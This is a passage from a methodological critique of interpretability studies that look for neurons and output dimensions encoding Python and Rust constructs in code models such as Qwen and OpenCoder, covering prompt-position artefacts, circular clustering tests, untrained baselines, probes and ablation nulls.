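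How far the problem applies also depends on how often other code follows the construct. If a share $t$ of a pair's prompts has this trailing code, a dimension that responds to the construct's own ending will be active on only $1-t$ of them. The 80% filter removes that dimension once $t$ exceeds 20%, so the strict headline figures would then be free of this artefact, but the 20% filter would keep the dimension until $t$ exceeded 80%. Wilam doesn't report how common trailing code is. Selecting 50 prompts per pair could also have changed the proportion, since the selection favoured prompts that the model could predict well.

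The `return` results are some evidence that distance from the keyword isn't the full explanation, unless the `return` prompts happen to have long expressions after the keyword. A `return` statement often ends about as close to its keyword as an `import` or `assert` statement does, yet `return` seems to have a low concept fraction in Python. Wilam reports a fraction 7.2 times as high in Rust, and since no fraction can exceed 1, the Python figure is at most 0.14. If the ratio comes from Qwen, that is less than half the atomic statements' average of 0.314. The atomic statements also had no advantage in DeepSeek, although the prompts had the same design.

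Position can change which neurons a study selects, though. In the calibrated study, Wilam read OpenCoder at the construct's first token and tested the effect of adding code before it. For `for`, 49% of the construct's neurons were sensitive to the added code. Part of this effect came from how the study adjusted for position, but 31% remained sensitive when Wilam held that adjustment constant. If a study reads the model at the end of the prompt, the code after the keyword could also affect which neurons it selects.

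The first check is to list, for each construct, the final token of every prompt in the 63,800 released prompts and in the checker prompts. If the atomic statements' endings differ from those of their checker prompts more than other constructs' endings do, position could account for much of their advantage. One could then add the same line, such as `done = True`, to the end of every prompt in both sets and repeat the extraction. Any concept-only dimensions that remain can't be responding to a difference in the last token. If they disappear, the result is harder to interpret, because the model may represent the construct at the keyword but not at the added line, which is a reason to read at the keyword as well.

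### What the builtins rule out

The best general reply to these objections is that the same pipeline gives different results for builtins. Wilam used the same thresholds, consistency filter, kinds of checker prompt and reading position for keywords and builtins. If the procedure created concept-only dimensions from any input, it should have created them for `print` and `len`, but it found none for any builtin at the strict threshold in layer 5.

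This is strong evidence against any artefact that affects all items alike. A permissive threshold or a few always-active dimensions should produce similar results in both groups.

It is weaker evidence against an artefact of position, because the intersection is more likely to remove position-dependent dimensions from builtins than from constructs. The contexts of a construct use different builtins, so a loop over a `list` becomes a loop over a `range`, but the overall shape of the code, and perhaps its ending, stays the same. The contexts of a builtin use different constructs, so `print` may appear with a loop in one context and a class definition in the next, and the layout, length and ending of the code vary much more. A dimension that responds to the way a `for` prompt ends can therefore survive every context of `for`, but one that responds to the way some `print` prompts end will fail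 in the others.

The position account therefore also predicts concept-only dimensions for constructs and few or none for builtins. It is similar to Wilam's explanation that the builtins' figures are low because the intersection removes whatever depends on the setting.

In Rust, the counterparts of builtins score nearly as high as non-atomic constructs, so the contrast between the two depends on the language or the prompts. A fairer comparison would vary the setting of each construct as widely as that of each builtin. Researchers could put the same `for` loop inside a condition, after an import and before a class definition, with many different endings, and keep only the dimensions active in all of them. If the concept-only dimensions remain after this stricter filtering, the contrast with builtins becomes much more convincing.

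### Choosing a group and testing it on the same data

The groups of constructs raise a separate statistical problem called *circular analysis*. Wilam tested the nine Rust type and trait names on the same data that had suggested grouping them.

Pairs are the simplest case, and 57 items form 1,596 of them. Even if the similarities between items are pure noise, one pair has to be the most similar. If we pick that pair and compare it with all the others, it ranks first of 1,596, which gives a p-value of about 0.0006. We would get this p-value from every dataset, whether or not it has any structure.

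There are even more possible groups at larger sizes. There are about nine billion ways to pick nine items from 57, so about nine million of those groups are always in the top 0.1% for similarity. A p-value below 0.001 is therefore much less informative for nine names that the tree suggested than for nine names that someone had chosen beforehand.

Wilam's four groups also have nine members each, which leaves out 21 of the 57 Rust items. Some of those 21 may have had empty concept-only sets, but cutting a tree at a fixed height rarely produces four equal groups. It seems likely that Wilam chose the groups partly by eye. This makes the selection harder to correct for, because nobody can repeat such a choice automatically on thousands of random datasets.

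*Selective inference* is the branch of statistics that adjusts a test for the selection that came before it. Here the adjustment would be a permutation test that repeats the clustering:

1. Fix the rules before looking at the results. For example, use Ward linkage, cut the tree into a set number of clusters, ignore clusters with fewer than five members, and record the average Jaccard similarity of the tightest remaining cluster. Call this $T$.
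2. Arrange the concept-only sets as a table with a row for each name and a column for each output dimension. Shuffle the table while keeping all row and column totals the same. If `Debug` has dimension 8 but not 15, and `Vec` has 15 but not 8, the two can swap. Each name then keeps the size of its set, and each dimension remains as common as before.
3. Run the same clustering on the shuffled table and record the similarity of its tightest cluster, $T_b$.
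4. Repeat this $B$ times. The p-value is

$$p = \frac{1 + \#\{b : T_b \ge T\}}{B + 1}.$$

The test now compares the real cluster with the best cluster that the same search finds in shuffled data. Since the test uses only the tightest cluster each time, it also corrects for looking at several groups. If the researcher chose the layer after seeing the trees, step 3 should search all the layers too. Layer 14 is the middle of Qwen's 28 layers and Wilam used it for several comparisons, so it may have been a default. The test needs only the released masks and could run on an ordinary computer.

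A shuffle that didn't keep the column totals would make almost any group look unusually tight, because even random groups of Rust names have an average Jaccard similarity of 0.112. Two random sets that each contain a share $f$ of a layer's dimensions have an expected similarity of about $f/(2-f)$, so each would need about 20% of Qwen's 3,584 dimensions, or roughly 720, to reach 0.112. The concept-only sets that Wilam lists for Python range from 44 to 473 dimensions. If the Rust sets are similar in size, even unrelated names share more dimensions than independent random sets would, probably because some dimensions distinguish nearly all construct prompts from nearly all checker prompts.

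The type and trait group would probably pass the corrected test. Its similarity was 0.535, while the other three groups reached only 0.129 to 0.199. Because Wilam took those three from the same tree, they give a rough idea of how much selection can raise the similarity. The two middle groups probably wouldn't pass.

The evidence for the six atomic statements is stronger, at least in the dense models. Wilam had named them in the sparse-model study before looking for them in Qwen and DeepSeek, so the later test was not circular in the same way. In the sparse model, the strength of the evidence depends on the size of the layer-3 cluster, which Wilam doesn't report. If it contains only those six of the 106 items, coincidence is very unlikely. But cutting a tree into four clusters often leaves one very large one. If that cluster held 70% of the items, six unrelated items would have a 12% chance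 of all landing in it in any one layer, and a 63% chance of doing so in at least one of eight independent layers.

In the calibrated study, Wilam avoided this problem by scoring the clusters against categories taken from the language itself, such as Python's exception classes, and not from the tree. Shuffling the category labels is therefore a fair test of whether the clusters match the categories.

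The corrected test still wouldn't rule out the prompts as the cause of a cluster. If the prompts for `Debug` and `Copy` end in the same way, the dimensions that respond to this ending will appear together in both sets. Shuffling breaks up that pattern, so the real cluster will stand out from the shuffled data and pass the test. To rule this out, a researcher could choose the groups using prompts from one set of templates and measure their similarity using prompts from another set, written independently and with different endings.

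## What remains when the prompts are controlled and the noise is measured?

Prompt endings can't create a cluster if the researcher records the neurons before the model reaches those endings. In the calibrated study of November 2026, Wilam records each hidden neuron at the construct's first token, such as the `for` that opens a loop.

The change also narrows what the study can find. At `for`, the model has not yet processed the loop variable, the collection or the body. The reading can show that the model treats this `for` as the start of a loop rather than as an English word, but not how the model handles the loop afterwards.

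The model, OpenCoder-1.5B, has 24 layers according to *OpenCoder* (2024), and therefore 147,456 hidden neurons. Each neuron gets one number per construct, and a construct's numbers across all neurons form its *calibrated concept profile*. In this study, "construct" also covers builtin names such as `len`.

### Three sets of prompts

A neuron's activation at `for` differs from one loop to the next, so any single figure is an average over some population of prompts. Wilam argues that researchers should state the population. The calibrated study therefore lists the features that can vary around a construct, including names, numbers, nesting, neighbouring statements and length. A program then samples each feature at the rate found in 253,398 public Python files, which stand in for OpenCoder's unreleased training data.

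There are three sets of prompts:

- Set A contains the construct in its normal role, for example a `for` loop.
- Set B contains the same token outside that role, in a comment, a string, a docstring or a longer name.
- Set C is ordinary code, generated without regard to any particular construct. It shows how each neuron usually behaves.

Each construct has eight *cores*, basic shapes such as a loop over a `range` with a counter in its body. The program places every core in 90 surroundings, which gives 720 prompts for set A. It builds another 720 for set B. It then draws both sets a second time, with the same cores but new surroundings. The two draws are called *twins*, and the difference between their profiles measures the noise.

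The program doesn't use the model to choose prompts, whereas Wilam selected the prompts for *CSP-Atlas* using the model's probabilities. But because the program fills in names at random, the new prompts contain unrealistic lines such as `for newpath in closing_brace_pos_store.closing_brace_pos:`, and nobody has checked whether the neurons respond the same way to real code.

A construct must also begin with the same token in at least 80% of its prompts. Of the 188 constructs, 19 fail this requirement, including assignments, calls, and function and class definitions. The remaining 169 consist of 143 builtin names and 26 elements of the grammar, and this imbalance affects several of the results.

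### One neuron, step by step

Wilam expresses each activation relative to the neuron's usual spread on ordinary code. Since that spread depends on where in the code the neuron is read, the study sorts positions into 20 cells, defined by four classes of token and five equal parts of the prompt. If the activation of neuron $j$ on prompt $s$ is $x_j(s)$, and its mean and spread over set C in the matching cell are $\mu_j$ and $\sigma_j$, then

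$$z_j(s) = \frac{x_j(s) - \mu_j}{\sigma_j}, \qquad \pi_j = \operatorname{mean}_{A} z_j - \operatorname{mean}_{B} z_j.$$

The number $\pi_j$ is the neuron's entry in the profile. Here is an invented neuron, with two prompts per set instead of 720:

| Prompt | Position of `for` | Activation | Usual mean | Usual spread | $z$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: loop | Second fifth | 1.9 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 3.0 |
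| A: loop | Fourth fifth | 1.8 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 1.5 |
| B: comment | Second fifth | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| B: string | Fourth fifth | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.5 |

The average $z$ is 2.25 for the loops and 0.75 for the other uses, so the entry is 1.5. This means the neuron's average response to the loops is higher than its average response to the other uses by 1.5 times its usual spread. A neuron with a raw difference of 3 and a usual spread of 10 would have an entry of only 0.3.

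The earlier method would have discarded this neuron, because its activation is above the fixed threshold of 0.5 on all four prompts.

The last step is to select the 5% of neurons with the largest entries, which is always 7,373 neurons. Wilam calls these neurons the construct's *carriers*.

Averages hide some differences between neurons. A neuron with $z$ = 2 on every loop has the same average as one with $z$ = 4 on loops inside functions and 0 on the rest. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) tested 18 ways of scoring how well a description fits a neuron. A simple difference in average activation was among the scores that failed the paper's checks, and the paper advises against relying on it alone. A large entry in a profile therefore doesn't mean that the neuron responds to all loops, or only to loops.

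The choice of cells also affects the carrier sets. *Neurons in Large Language Models* (2023) describes neurons that are active only at the first few positions of a text, whatever it contains. Wilam's fifths are relative to the length of the prompt, and set C's prompts are longer than set A's (98 tokens against 57 on average). The second fifth of a typical prompt therefore covers roughly tokens 20 to 39 in set C but 12 to 23 in set A, so the usual spread comes from later positions than the ones it adjusts. When Wilam used coarser cells, the new carrier sets shared a median of 73% to 87% of their members with the originals, depending on the cells. Most of these alternatives changed the sets more than redrawing the prompts did.

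### The nine checks

Before interpreting any profile, Wilam runs nine checks on the prompts and the model. Only the two that compare a profile with a null can stop the analysis. The other seven measure how much the results depend on particular choices. Wilam expresses distances between profiles as multiples of the usual distance between twins, so a shift of 1 is no larger than the noise.

| What the check asks | Constructs tested | Result |
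|---|---|---|
| Do the twins give the same profile? | 188 | Median cosine similarity of 0.986 |
| How many prompts are enough? | 31 | A median of 56 out of 720 gives a cosine of 0.99 with the full profile |
| Does adding code before the construct matter? | 31 | It affects a median of 2.4% of neurons, but more than 5% for eight statements |
| Does the mixture of prompts matter? | 188 | The profile shifts by a median of 2.34, and by less than 1 for only four constructs |
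| Are the error intervals wide enough? | 188 | Yes at the median, but they are too narrow for 33 constructs |
| Do sets A and B contain the same neighbouring constructs? | 8 | No |
| Does a profile remain if the labels A and B are shuffled? | 31 | The real profile is a median of 10.7 times the null's 95th percentile (lowest 7.2) |
| Do two halves of the same set give a profile? | 31 | The real profile is a median of 12.8 times the null's 95th percentile (lowest 6.0) |
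| Does the minimum allowed spread matter? | 188 | Hardly at all, with a median shift of 0.004 |

The two nulls show that the arithmetic doesn't produce profiles this large from just any data. Shuffling the labels leaves only sampling noise, and every real profile is far larger. But the factor of 10.7 depends on the number of prompts, so it doesn't measure how strongly the model distinguishes loops from comments. Sampling noise shrinks with the square root of the number of prompts, so a quarter as many prompts would give a factor of about 5 with the same model. The nulls also don't show which difference between the two sets the neurons respond to, since any consistent difference would pass both tests.

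The 0.986 agreement between twins is also a weaker test than it appears, because both twins use the same eight cores. Wilam acknowledges that this makes the noise estimate too small, and instead calculates error intervals by resampling the cores. For the keyword `for`, even resampling adds little variety to set A, because its cores differ in what the loop runs over and what its body contains, which both come after the token where Wilam reads the model. Nobody has yet compared two batteries of prompts with different cores.

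The mixture of prompts is a bigger problem. When Wilam changed the proportions of features such as nesting and surrounding code, without rerunning the model, the typical profile moved more than twice as far as it did between twins. The old and new profiles were still similar, with a median cosine of 0.91. But a profile describes the response to a construct in one declared population of prompts, so a study with another population would get somewhat different neurons. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) reports that circuits also change when researchers rephrase the prompts, even in sparse models.

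### Neighbouring constructs

The check on neighbouring constructs applies to eight compound statements: `for`, `while`, `if`, `with`, `try`, `match`, and function and class definitions. Wilam intended the frequency of every neighbouring construct to differ by at most 15 percentage points between sets A and B, but the largest differences were between 19 and 68 points. For example, every prompt in set B for `while` contains a comparison, but only 69% of those in set A do. A neuron that responds to comparisons could therefore affect the profile of `while`.

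Wilam could correct the mismatch for only two of the eight statements, `for` and `with`, by giving some prompts in set B more weight. The correction moved the `for` profile by 2.95 times the distance between twins and the `with` profile by 5.50 times. The corrected carriers of `for` matched the originals about as well as the noise allows, but those of `with` shared only 77% with the originals, while twins shared 92% to 94%. Wilam kept the uncorrected profiles because the correction relied on only a fifth to a third of the prompts.

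The published mismatch probably overstates the problem in some cases and understates it in others. It counts neighbouring constructs anywhere in the prompt, but only those before the keyword can affect the activation. An `if` inside a loop's body comes after `for`, so it can't affect the activation there, but an `if` on the line above might. Counting only the code before the keyword would give a more useful figure, and the released prompts make that possible.

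### The untrained network

*Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) shows why a comparison with an untrained network is necessary. The researchers trained sparse autoencoders, which are small networks that break activations into separate features, on trained and random versions of Pythia models. A language model described the features, and the researchers scored how well the descriptions predicted where each feature was active. In many settings, the random models scored about as well as the trained ones.

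Features from random models differed in kind from those in trained models. They tended to respond to only one or a few tokens, and they didn't become more varied in later layers. This makes sense, because a random network still receives the same vector every time a given token occurs. A detector for the word `for` may therefore need no training, so researchers have to subtract the response to the token before they can claim anything about loops.

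Wilam applied the full procedure to two untrained copies of OpenCoder, with these results:

| | Untrained | Trained |
|---|---|---|
| Cosine similarity between twins | 0.71–0.72 | 0.98–0.99 |
| Size of the profile | 6.1–6.3 | 48.7–68.8 |
| Carriers shared by twins | 28% | 84% |

Training therefore makes the response roughly eight to eleven times larger and much more consistent. This is the best evidence so far that a code model learns to distinguish constructs from their keywords, because neither the arithmetic nor the architecture can account for a difference that large.

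It doesn't follow that the model has learned grammar in particular, because set B is nearly all comments, strings, docstrings and names, while set A is working code. A trained model could easily have neurons that are active in working code and inactive in comments, as Gurnee and colleagues found in Pythia. Those neurons would have large entries for every construct, whether or not the model represented loops separately from imports.

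The table also shows that chance is too low a baseline. Two random sets of 5% would share 5% of their members, but the untrained network's twins share 28%.

### A cluster of 7,373 neurons

The studies of output dimensions suggested that a keyword might have a small, dedicated group of units. In the sparse model, the strict threshold left about three units per construct in a layer, and in Qwen the concept-only set for `for` had 44. The calibrated study finds far larger groups, partly because its rule selects a fixed share of neurons, so even the untrained network has 7,373 carriers for every construct.

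The share of the response that those neurons account for is more informative. Wilam squares the entries in a profile and calculates how much of the total belongs to the largest 5%. For the keyword `for`, this share is 50.5% at the end of training, against 39% in the untrained network. If the entries followed a bell curve, the 5% with the largest absolute values would account for about 28%. The response to `for` is therefore somewhat concentrated, but about half lies outside the carriers.

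Most constructs are more concentrated than that, with a median of about 67%. In the companion study of training, Wilam found that the top 5% already accounted for at least half of the response for 167 of the 169 constructs at the first saved checkpoint. The two exceptions, `for` and `import`, are among the keywords that cluster studies most often use as examples.

Builtins are just as concentrated as keywords (67.3% versus 66.6%), although they had almost no concept-only dimensions in *CSP-Atlas*. Under the calibrated method, every builtin that Wilam compared with the two nulls had a profile well above both.

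The carriers are also spread across layers. Those of `for` occur in all 24, and the average position of its response is close to the middle of the model. Neurons that are carriers for both indented and unindented `for` tokens are mixed with neurons that are carriers for only one kind.

Carriers also tend to be shared by many constructs. The carriers of `for` are up to five times as common among the neurons that belong to the most carrier sets as they would be if spread evenly. Some of this excess follows by definition, because a neuron that belongs to 42 of the 169 sets has a 25% chance of being in a randomly chosen set, five times the usual 5%. Almost any construct would therefore show the same pattern.

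The distribution of neurons across the sets is better evidence. If each construct had an independent set, only about 0.02% of neurons would belong to no set. Wilam found 11%, along with three neurons that belong to all 169 sets. The model has a limited pool of neurons that respond to constructs, and the same neurons recur across sets. A neuron that belongs to every set can't be specific to any keyword, and may only distinguish working code from comments and strings. However, 143 of the sets are for builtin names, so a neuron that belongs to many sets may respond mostly to builtins.

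Removing the carriers harms the model's predictions for most of the constructs tested, but the set of carrier neurons keeps changing throughout training. The calibrated study therefore supports a learned response to each construct, spread over thousands of partly shared neurons, and offers little support for a compact cluster that belongs to one keyword.

### One word with two roles

A pure token detector and a general iteration detector should both treat the `for` of a loop and the `for` of a list comprehension alike. Wilam found that the loop shares only 25.0% to 26.6% of its carriers with the comprehensions. Twins for the loop share 87%, so noise can't explain the difference. Similarly, `if` as a statement and `if` inside an expression share only 26.6%.

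These percentages are shares of one set, unlike the Jaccard similarities in the earlier studies. For sets of equal size, a 25% overlap corresponds to a Jaccard similarity of 0.14.

Wilam reports in the companion study that two constructs chosen at random from the 169 share a median of 13%. This is a better baseline for judging the overlap of a quarter than the 5% expected by chance, because it includes the neurons that respond to working code in general. Having the same keyword and a similar meaning therefore adds only about 12 to 14 percentage points, or roughly 900 to 1,000 neurons.

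The reverse comparison keeps the role the same and changes the token, from the indented to the unindented `for`. The carriers of these two kinds of loop overlap by 49%, well above the overlap between loops and comprehensions, so role matters more than token. The loops still differ more than redrawing the prompts can explain, since twins share about 84% in each case. Some of that difference may come from the setting, because the indented loops are inside a function or method and the unindented ones are not.

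### Which constructs share carriers

To find out which constructs resemble each other, Wilam grouped all 169 by the overlap of their carriers, using between 2 and 32 clusters. Wilam then compared how well the clusters matched existing categories with how well they matched 1,000 random shuffles of the category labels.

| Category | Members | Purity of the clusters | Recovered? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exception classes | 69 | 1.00 | Yes |
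| Warning classes | 12 | 1.00 | Yes |
| Builtin functions | 43 | 0.86 | Yes |
| Builtin types | 26 | 0.73 | Yes |
| Comprehensions | 4 | 1.00 | Yes |
| Statements and expressions | | | No |
| Compound statements | | | No |
| Statements that bind a name | | | No |
| Statements and their required parts | | | No |

Purity is the share of a cluster's members that belong to the category. The clusters also separate builtin names from elements of the grammar. Wilam concludes that constructs share neurons according to their category in the language's inventory, such as exceptions or functions, and not their place in the grammar. The same kinds of category appeared when Wilam replaced the 20 cells with a single cell.

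The test has less power for grammar than for builtins, because only 26 of the 169 constructs are elements of the grammar. In a tree of mostly builtins, most of the branches could easily go to builtins, leaving few to separate kinds of statement. Repeating the analysis on the 26 alone would be fairer. A small group can still show up, as the four comprehensions did, but these also all contain the word `for` and look much alike before it.

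The categories that the test did recover might partly come from the prompts. Exceptions usually follow `raise` or `except`, and function names usually appear where a call can begin. If the prompts follow these patterns, constructs in the same category will have similar code just before the point where Wilam reads the model. The companion study shows how prompts can mislead. Neurons that stopped being carriers for one construct seemed to move to constructs that shared a token with it, at 1.4 to 1.8 times the expected rate. Wilam traced this to words such as `range`, which appeared in the loop prompts in set A but not in set B. Without the affected pairs, the rate fell below chance.

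Wilam doesn't report the same clustering analysis for the untrained network. Running it would be a direct test, and an easy one because the released data include the carriers of every construct in both untrained copies. If exceptions also cluster there, the prompts are enough to explain the group.

Wilam also points to pairs in which a statement and a builtin do the same job. `del` and `delattr` share 20% of their carriers, and `global` and `globals` share 9.4%. Both pairs also have similar spellings. The second figure is below the 13% median for all pairs, so it is better evidence that the grammar shares little with the builtins than that `global` and `globals` have a common function.

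### The six atomic statements again

None of this directly tests whether `import`, `from … import`, `break`, `continue`, `pass` and `assert` belong together, because the category results, including those in the appendices, don't list them as a group. The nearest category is compound statements, which have the nested body that the six lack. The clusters didn't recover that category, which counts slightly against the idea that models organise statements by whether they have a body. But the six are only some of the statements without a body, so they could still form a group.

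The studies also differ in almost every respect that might matter:

| | Studies that reported the group | Calibrated study |
|---|---|---|
| Models | Sparse 8-layer model, Qwen, DeepSeek | OpenCoder-1.5B |
| Unit | Output dimension | Hidden neuron |
| Reading position | Last token of the prompt | First token of the construct |
| Selection | Above a fixed threshold, minus the checker mask | Largest 5% after standardising |
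| Clustering | One layer at a time | All layers together |

All six statements are among the 169 constructs, and Wilam released their carriers, so anyone can run the missing test. It would compare the average overlap of the group's 15 pairs with the same average for every possible set of six from the 26 grammar elements, 230,230 sets in all. The test would need no correction for selection, because the group comes from an earlier study of a different model.

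A high overlap would strongly support the group, since the prompt endings could no longer produce it. A low overlap would be harder to interpret. It might mean that the original group came from short prompts that ended near the keyword. But the model could also register only at the last token that a statement is complete, and the calibrated study does not examine that token. Repeating the calibrated method at the last token, with the same line added to every prompt, would help separate these explanations.

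### Why probes cannot settle it

Linear probes, which classify prompts by a weighted sum of activations, had already separated construct prompts from checker prompts in every layer of Qwen, with 97.6% to 99.7% accuracy. For the calibrated study, Wilam trained similar probes on one layer of OpenCoder at different stages of the model's training, and tested them on prompts from cores that weren't used to train them.

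| | Untrained | After 4 billion tokens | After 2 trillion tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median accuracy, 164 constructs | 65.3% | 99.8% | 99.9% |

These probes read the residual stream. Probes on hidden neurons, which covered only 31 constructs, reached 80.2% in the untrained network. The gap between untrained and trained models confirms that training makes the distinction much easier to read. With random labels, accuracy was 50%, so the probes weren't just memorising the prompts.

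After the first saved checkpoint, though, accuracy is too high to rank constructs or show changes during training, because nearly nine in ten constructs score at least 99%. Median accuracy is also 99.9% for telling loops from comprehensions, which should be harder. The profile can still show a difference between the two, because it gives the overlap between their sets of neurons.

High accuracy can also come from the probe itself rather than the model's representation, and *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019) introduced random-label tasks to measure the probe's contribution. *Excess Separability* (2026), a study of how to detect test questions in a model's training data, adds a second control. When the two groups of text differ on the surface, the probe should be compared with the best classifier that uses only those differences.

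Such a classifier would be very accurate at telling loops from comments, because it could check whether a `#` or an opening quotation mark comes before `for` on the same line. A probe with 99.9% accuracy would have almost no advantage over it, and that accuracy wouldn't show that the model represents loops. A better contrast would use two kinds of working code that look the same up to the keyword but give the keyword different roles. This is rarely possible in Python because the preceding code usually determines the keyword's role.

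Accuracy also does not show how many neurons are involved. A probe can combine thousands of weak signals into a nearly perfect answer, so it would succeed whether the response was confined to a compact cluster or widely distributed. In Qwen, Wilam found that probes were still more than 97% accurate for constructs with very small concept-only sets, where removing those sets had no measurable effect. The information could also be read from dimensions outside those sets. Limiting a probe to a few neurons would show how few are enough, though several different groups might do equally well, as Sharma and colleagues found for Java tokens.

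## Does removing the selected neurons harm the model's handling of the construct?

A probe can detect a distinction that the model never uses. To test whether the model relies on a construct's neurons, a researcher has to remove them and see which predictions get worse. Wilam did this in Qwen2.5-Coder-7B and OpenCoder-1.5B. Removal did some harm in both models, but neither experiment shows that a compact group of neurons is responsible for the model's handling of one construct.

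### Double dissociation

Damage to a network usually makes its predictions worse, so worse predictions on import statements mean little by themselves. In the July 2026 study, Wilam therefore sets two conditions and calls the combination a double dissociation. Removing the neurons for `import` should hurt predictions on import statements more than on checker prompts, where the word appears only in a string, a comment or a name. This guards against selecting neurons that only detect the token. The gap should also be larger than the gap after removing a random set of neurons of the same size, because import prompts may be more sensitive to any damage.

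In neuropsychology, the term has a stricter meaning that requires two injuries with opposite effects, such as one that impairs speaking but spares understanding and another that does the reverse. The first injury alone could impair speaking only because speaking is the harder task. The equivalent for code would be that removing the `import` neurons hurts imports more than `while` loops, and removing the `while` neurons hurts loops more than imports. Wilam reports no such comparison between constructs in either experiment.

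### Seven constructs in Qwen

Wilam set the concept-only output dimensions to zero in one layer of Qwen at a time and measured the log probability of a target token. The reported effect appears to be the change on construct prompts minus the change on checker prompts. For `import` it is −0.054, which means the target's probability falls by about 5% more on import statements than on checker prompts ($e^{-0.054} \approx 0.95$). If the probability on checker prompts didn't change, a target token with a probability of 60% on import statements would drop to about 57%.

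| Construct | Dimensions removed | Share of the layer's 3,584 | Layer | Effect | Effect of a random set | Wilam's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| `import` | 72 | 2.0% | 21 | −0.054 | −0.007 | Pass |
| `try` | 473 | 13.2% | 20 | −0.053 | +0.066 | Pass |
| `while` | 299 | 8.3% | 19 | −0.051 | +0.042 | Pass |
| `assert` | 176 | 4.9% | 18 | −0.032 | +0.004 | Pass |
| Function definition | 86 | 2.4% | 20 | −0.018 | −0.009 | Marginal |
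| `for` | 44 | 1.2% | 21 | −0.015 | −0.001 | Marginal |
| `break` | 362 | 10.1% | 19 | −0.032 | −0.066 | Fail |

The set for `try` is hard to call compact, since it covers more than an eighth of the MLP block's output in that layer. Removing it causes a drop of about 5%. The set for `for` is small, but removing it causes a drop of only 1.5%. In the table, only `import` combines a small set with one of the larger effects. Constructs with fewer than about 20 concept-only dimensions showed no measurable effect.

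Random removal moved the result by at most 0.009 for the four constructs with sets of 44 to 176 dimensions, and by 0.042 to 0.066 for `while`, `break` and `try`, which have about 300 to 470. The shift was upwards for two of those three and downwards for one. Neither Wilam nor the description of piotrwilam's code release states how many random sets formed the null. If each figure comes from a single random set, removing several hundred dimensions can shift the result by 0.05 in either direction by chance, and the effects for `try` and `while` are unremarkable. If each figure is an average over hundreds of sets, the gap of 0.119 between `try` and its null is the largest in the table.

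The choice of layer raises a similar problem. Wilam gives each effect at the "peak-effect layer", which suggests that the layer was chosen for the size of its effect. Qwen has 28 layers, and the lowest of 28 independent random values is on average about two standard deviations below the mean. The random figures for the four smaller sets have a spread of roughly 0.006, so picking the layer with the largest effect could produce about −0.012 from noise alone. The effects for `for` and function definitions are barely larger than that, while those for `import` and `assert` are well beyond it. The three large sets have a spread of about 0.06, so the same calculation gives −0.12, which is larger than any effect in the table. These are rough estimates from a handful of numbers, and neighbouring layers aren't independent. Still, they suggest that `import` and `assert` pass convincingly, and that `try`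 and `while` are uncertain until someone reports the spread of the null.

The positions of the seven layers are some evidence against pure noise, which would scatter them across the model. All seven lie between 18 and 21, close to where Qwen's concept fraction peaks. But the concept-only sets are probably also largest in that band, and removing more dimensions produces larger swings, which could explain the clustering.

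One remedy is to select neurons using some prompts and measure the effect of removing them on others. *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (2026) did this for attention heads in GPT-2 small. It selected the five heads, out of 144, whose removal most hurt a copying task. It then compared the effect of removing them on held-out prompts with the effect of removing heads from 1,000 random draws and 1,000 draws matched by layer. Removing the selected heads did more harm than either control. It was much less clear whether the heads were specific to copying, a result the paper describes as "not robust".

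Wilam explains the `break` result by saying that the token is rare and the model predicts it from general context, so removing any large set of neurons hurts. That may be right, but the explanation came after the result. The table covers only three of the six atomic statements (`break`, `import` and `assert`), so the ablation provides little evidence about whether the six belong together.

### Equal numbers, unequal perturbations

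A random set with the same number of dimensions is not necessarily an equal intervention. The 72 dimensions for `import` are on the list because their absolute activation exceeds 0.5 on import prompts and stays at or below 0.5 on checker prompts. Zeroing them therefore removes a vector of length at least

$$\sqrt{72} \times 0.5 \approx 4.2$$

on import prompts, and at most 4.2 on checker prompts. The selection rule guarantees a larger disturbance on the construct prompts, which could hurt them more even if the dimensions had nothing to do with imports. Random dimensions have no such built-in asymmetry, so the null in the table doesn't correct for it.

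Kousar and Zia (2026), in *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision*, show how much of the damage from removing part of a model can come from the size of the disturbance alone. In MambaVision, a family of image classifiers, they replaced the output of one block at a time with its average. They then repeated the test with the entries of the resulting change shuffled, which keeps its size the same. In the smallest model, the real and shuffled removals did practically the same damage, with an average difference between −0.044 and +0.016 percentage points of accuracy. Part of the reason is that removing any one block in that model lowers accuracy by only about a third of a point. In DeiT-Small, another image classifier, some real removals lowered accuracy by up to 4.2 points more than the shuffled version, so the method can detect a block whose content matters.

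The same control would suit Qwen. For each prompt, a researcher would take the 72 values that the ablation removes and subtract them from 72 other dimensions. The null would then match the real ablation in size on every import and checker prompt. *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding* (2026) uses a related method for sparse autoencoder features, adding random features until their combined contribution has the same norm as the one under test.

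A real effect can survive matching for activity. *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?* (2026) compared features that respond to a single token with random features of similar magnitude at the same positions in Gemma-2-2B. Removing the single-token features did more damage, even among the least active quarter.

It is also unclear exactly what the July experiment removed. The GPT-2 study points out that zeroing channels after an attention block's output projection doesn't isolate one head, because the projection has already mixed the heads together. Zeroing an output dimension has the same drawback, because it removes only part of each hidden neuron's contribution in the block.

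### Sixteen constructs in OpenCoder

In the calibrated study, Wilam tested the 16 constructs whose grammar restricts what can come next at some point. After `for x in y`, for example, Python requires a colon. Wilam set all 7,373 of a construct's carriers, which are hidden neurons before any mixing, to zero across all 24 layers at once and measured how much the loss rose at these restricted positions. Loss is in nats, the unit for natural logarithms, so a rise of 0.40 nats multiplies the correct token's probability by $e^{-0.40}$, or about 0.67. The table gives the rise minus the average rise for 200 random sets of the same size. Its last column comes from a separate comparison with 320 sets.

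| Training tokens | Median excess loss | 95% interval | Constructs above the random average | Constructs above all 320 random sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4.19 billion | 0.06 | 0.02–0.14 | 12 of 16 | 2 of 16 |
| 84 billion | 0.25 | 0.03–0.66 | 14 of 16 | 8 of 16 |
| 2.03 trillion | 0.40 | 0.10–0.70 | 14 of 16 | 8 of 16 |

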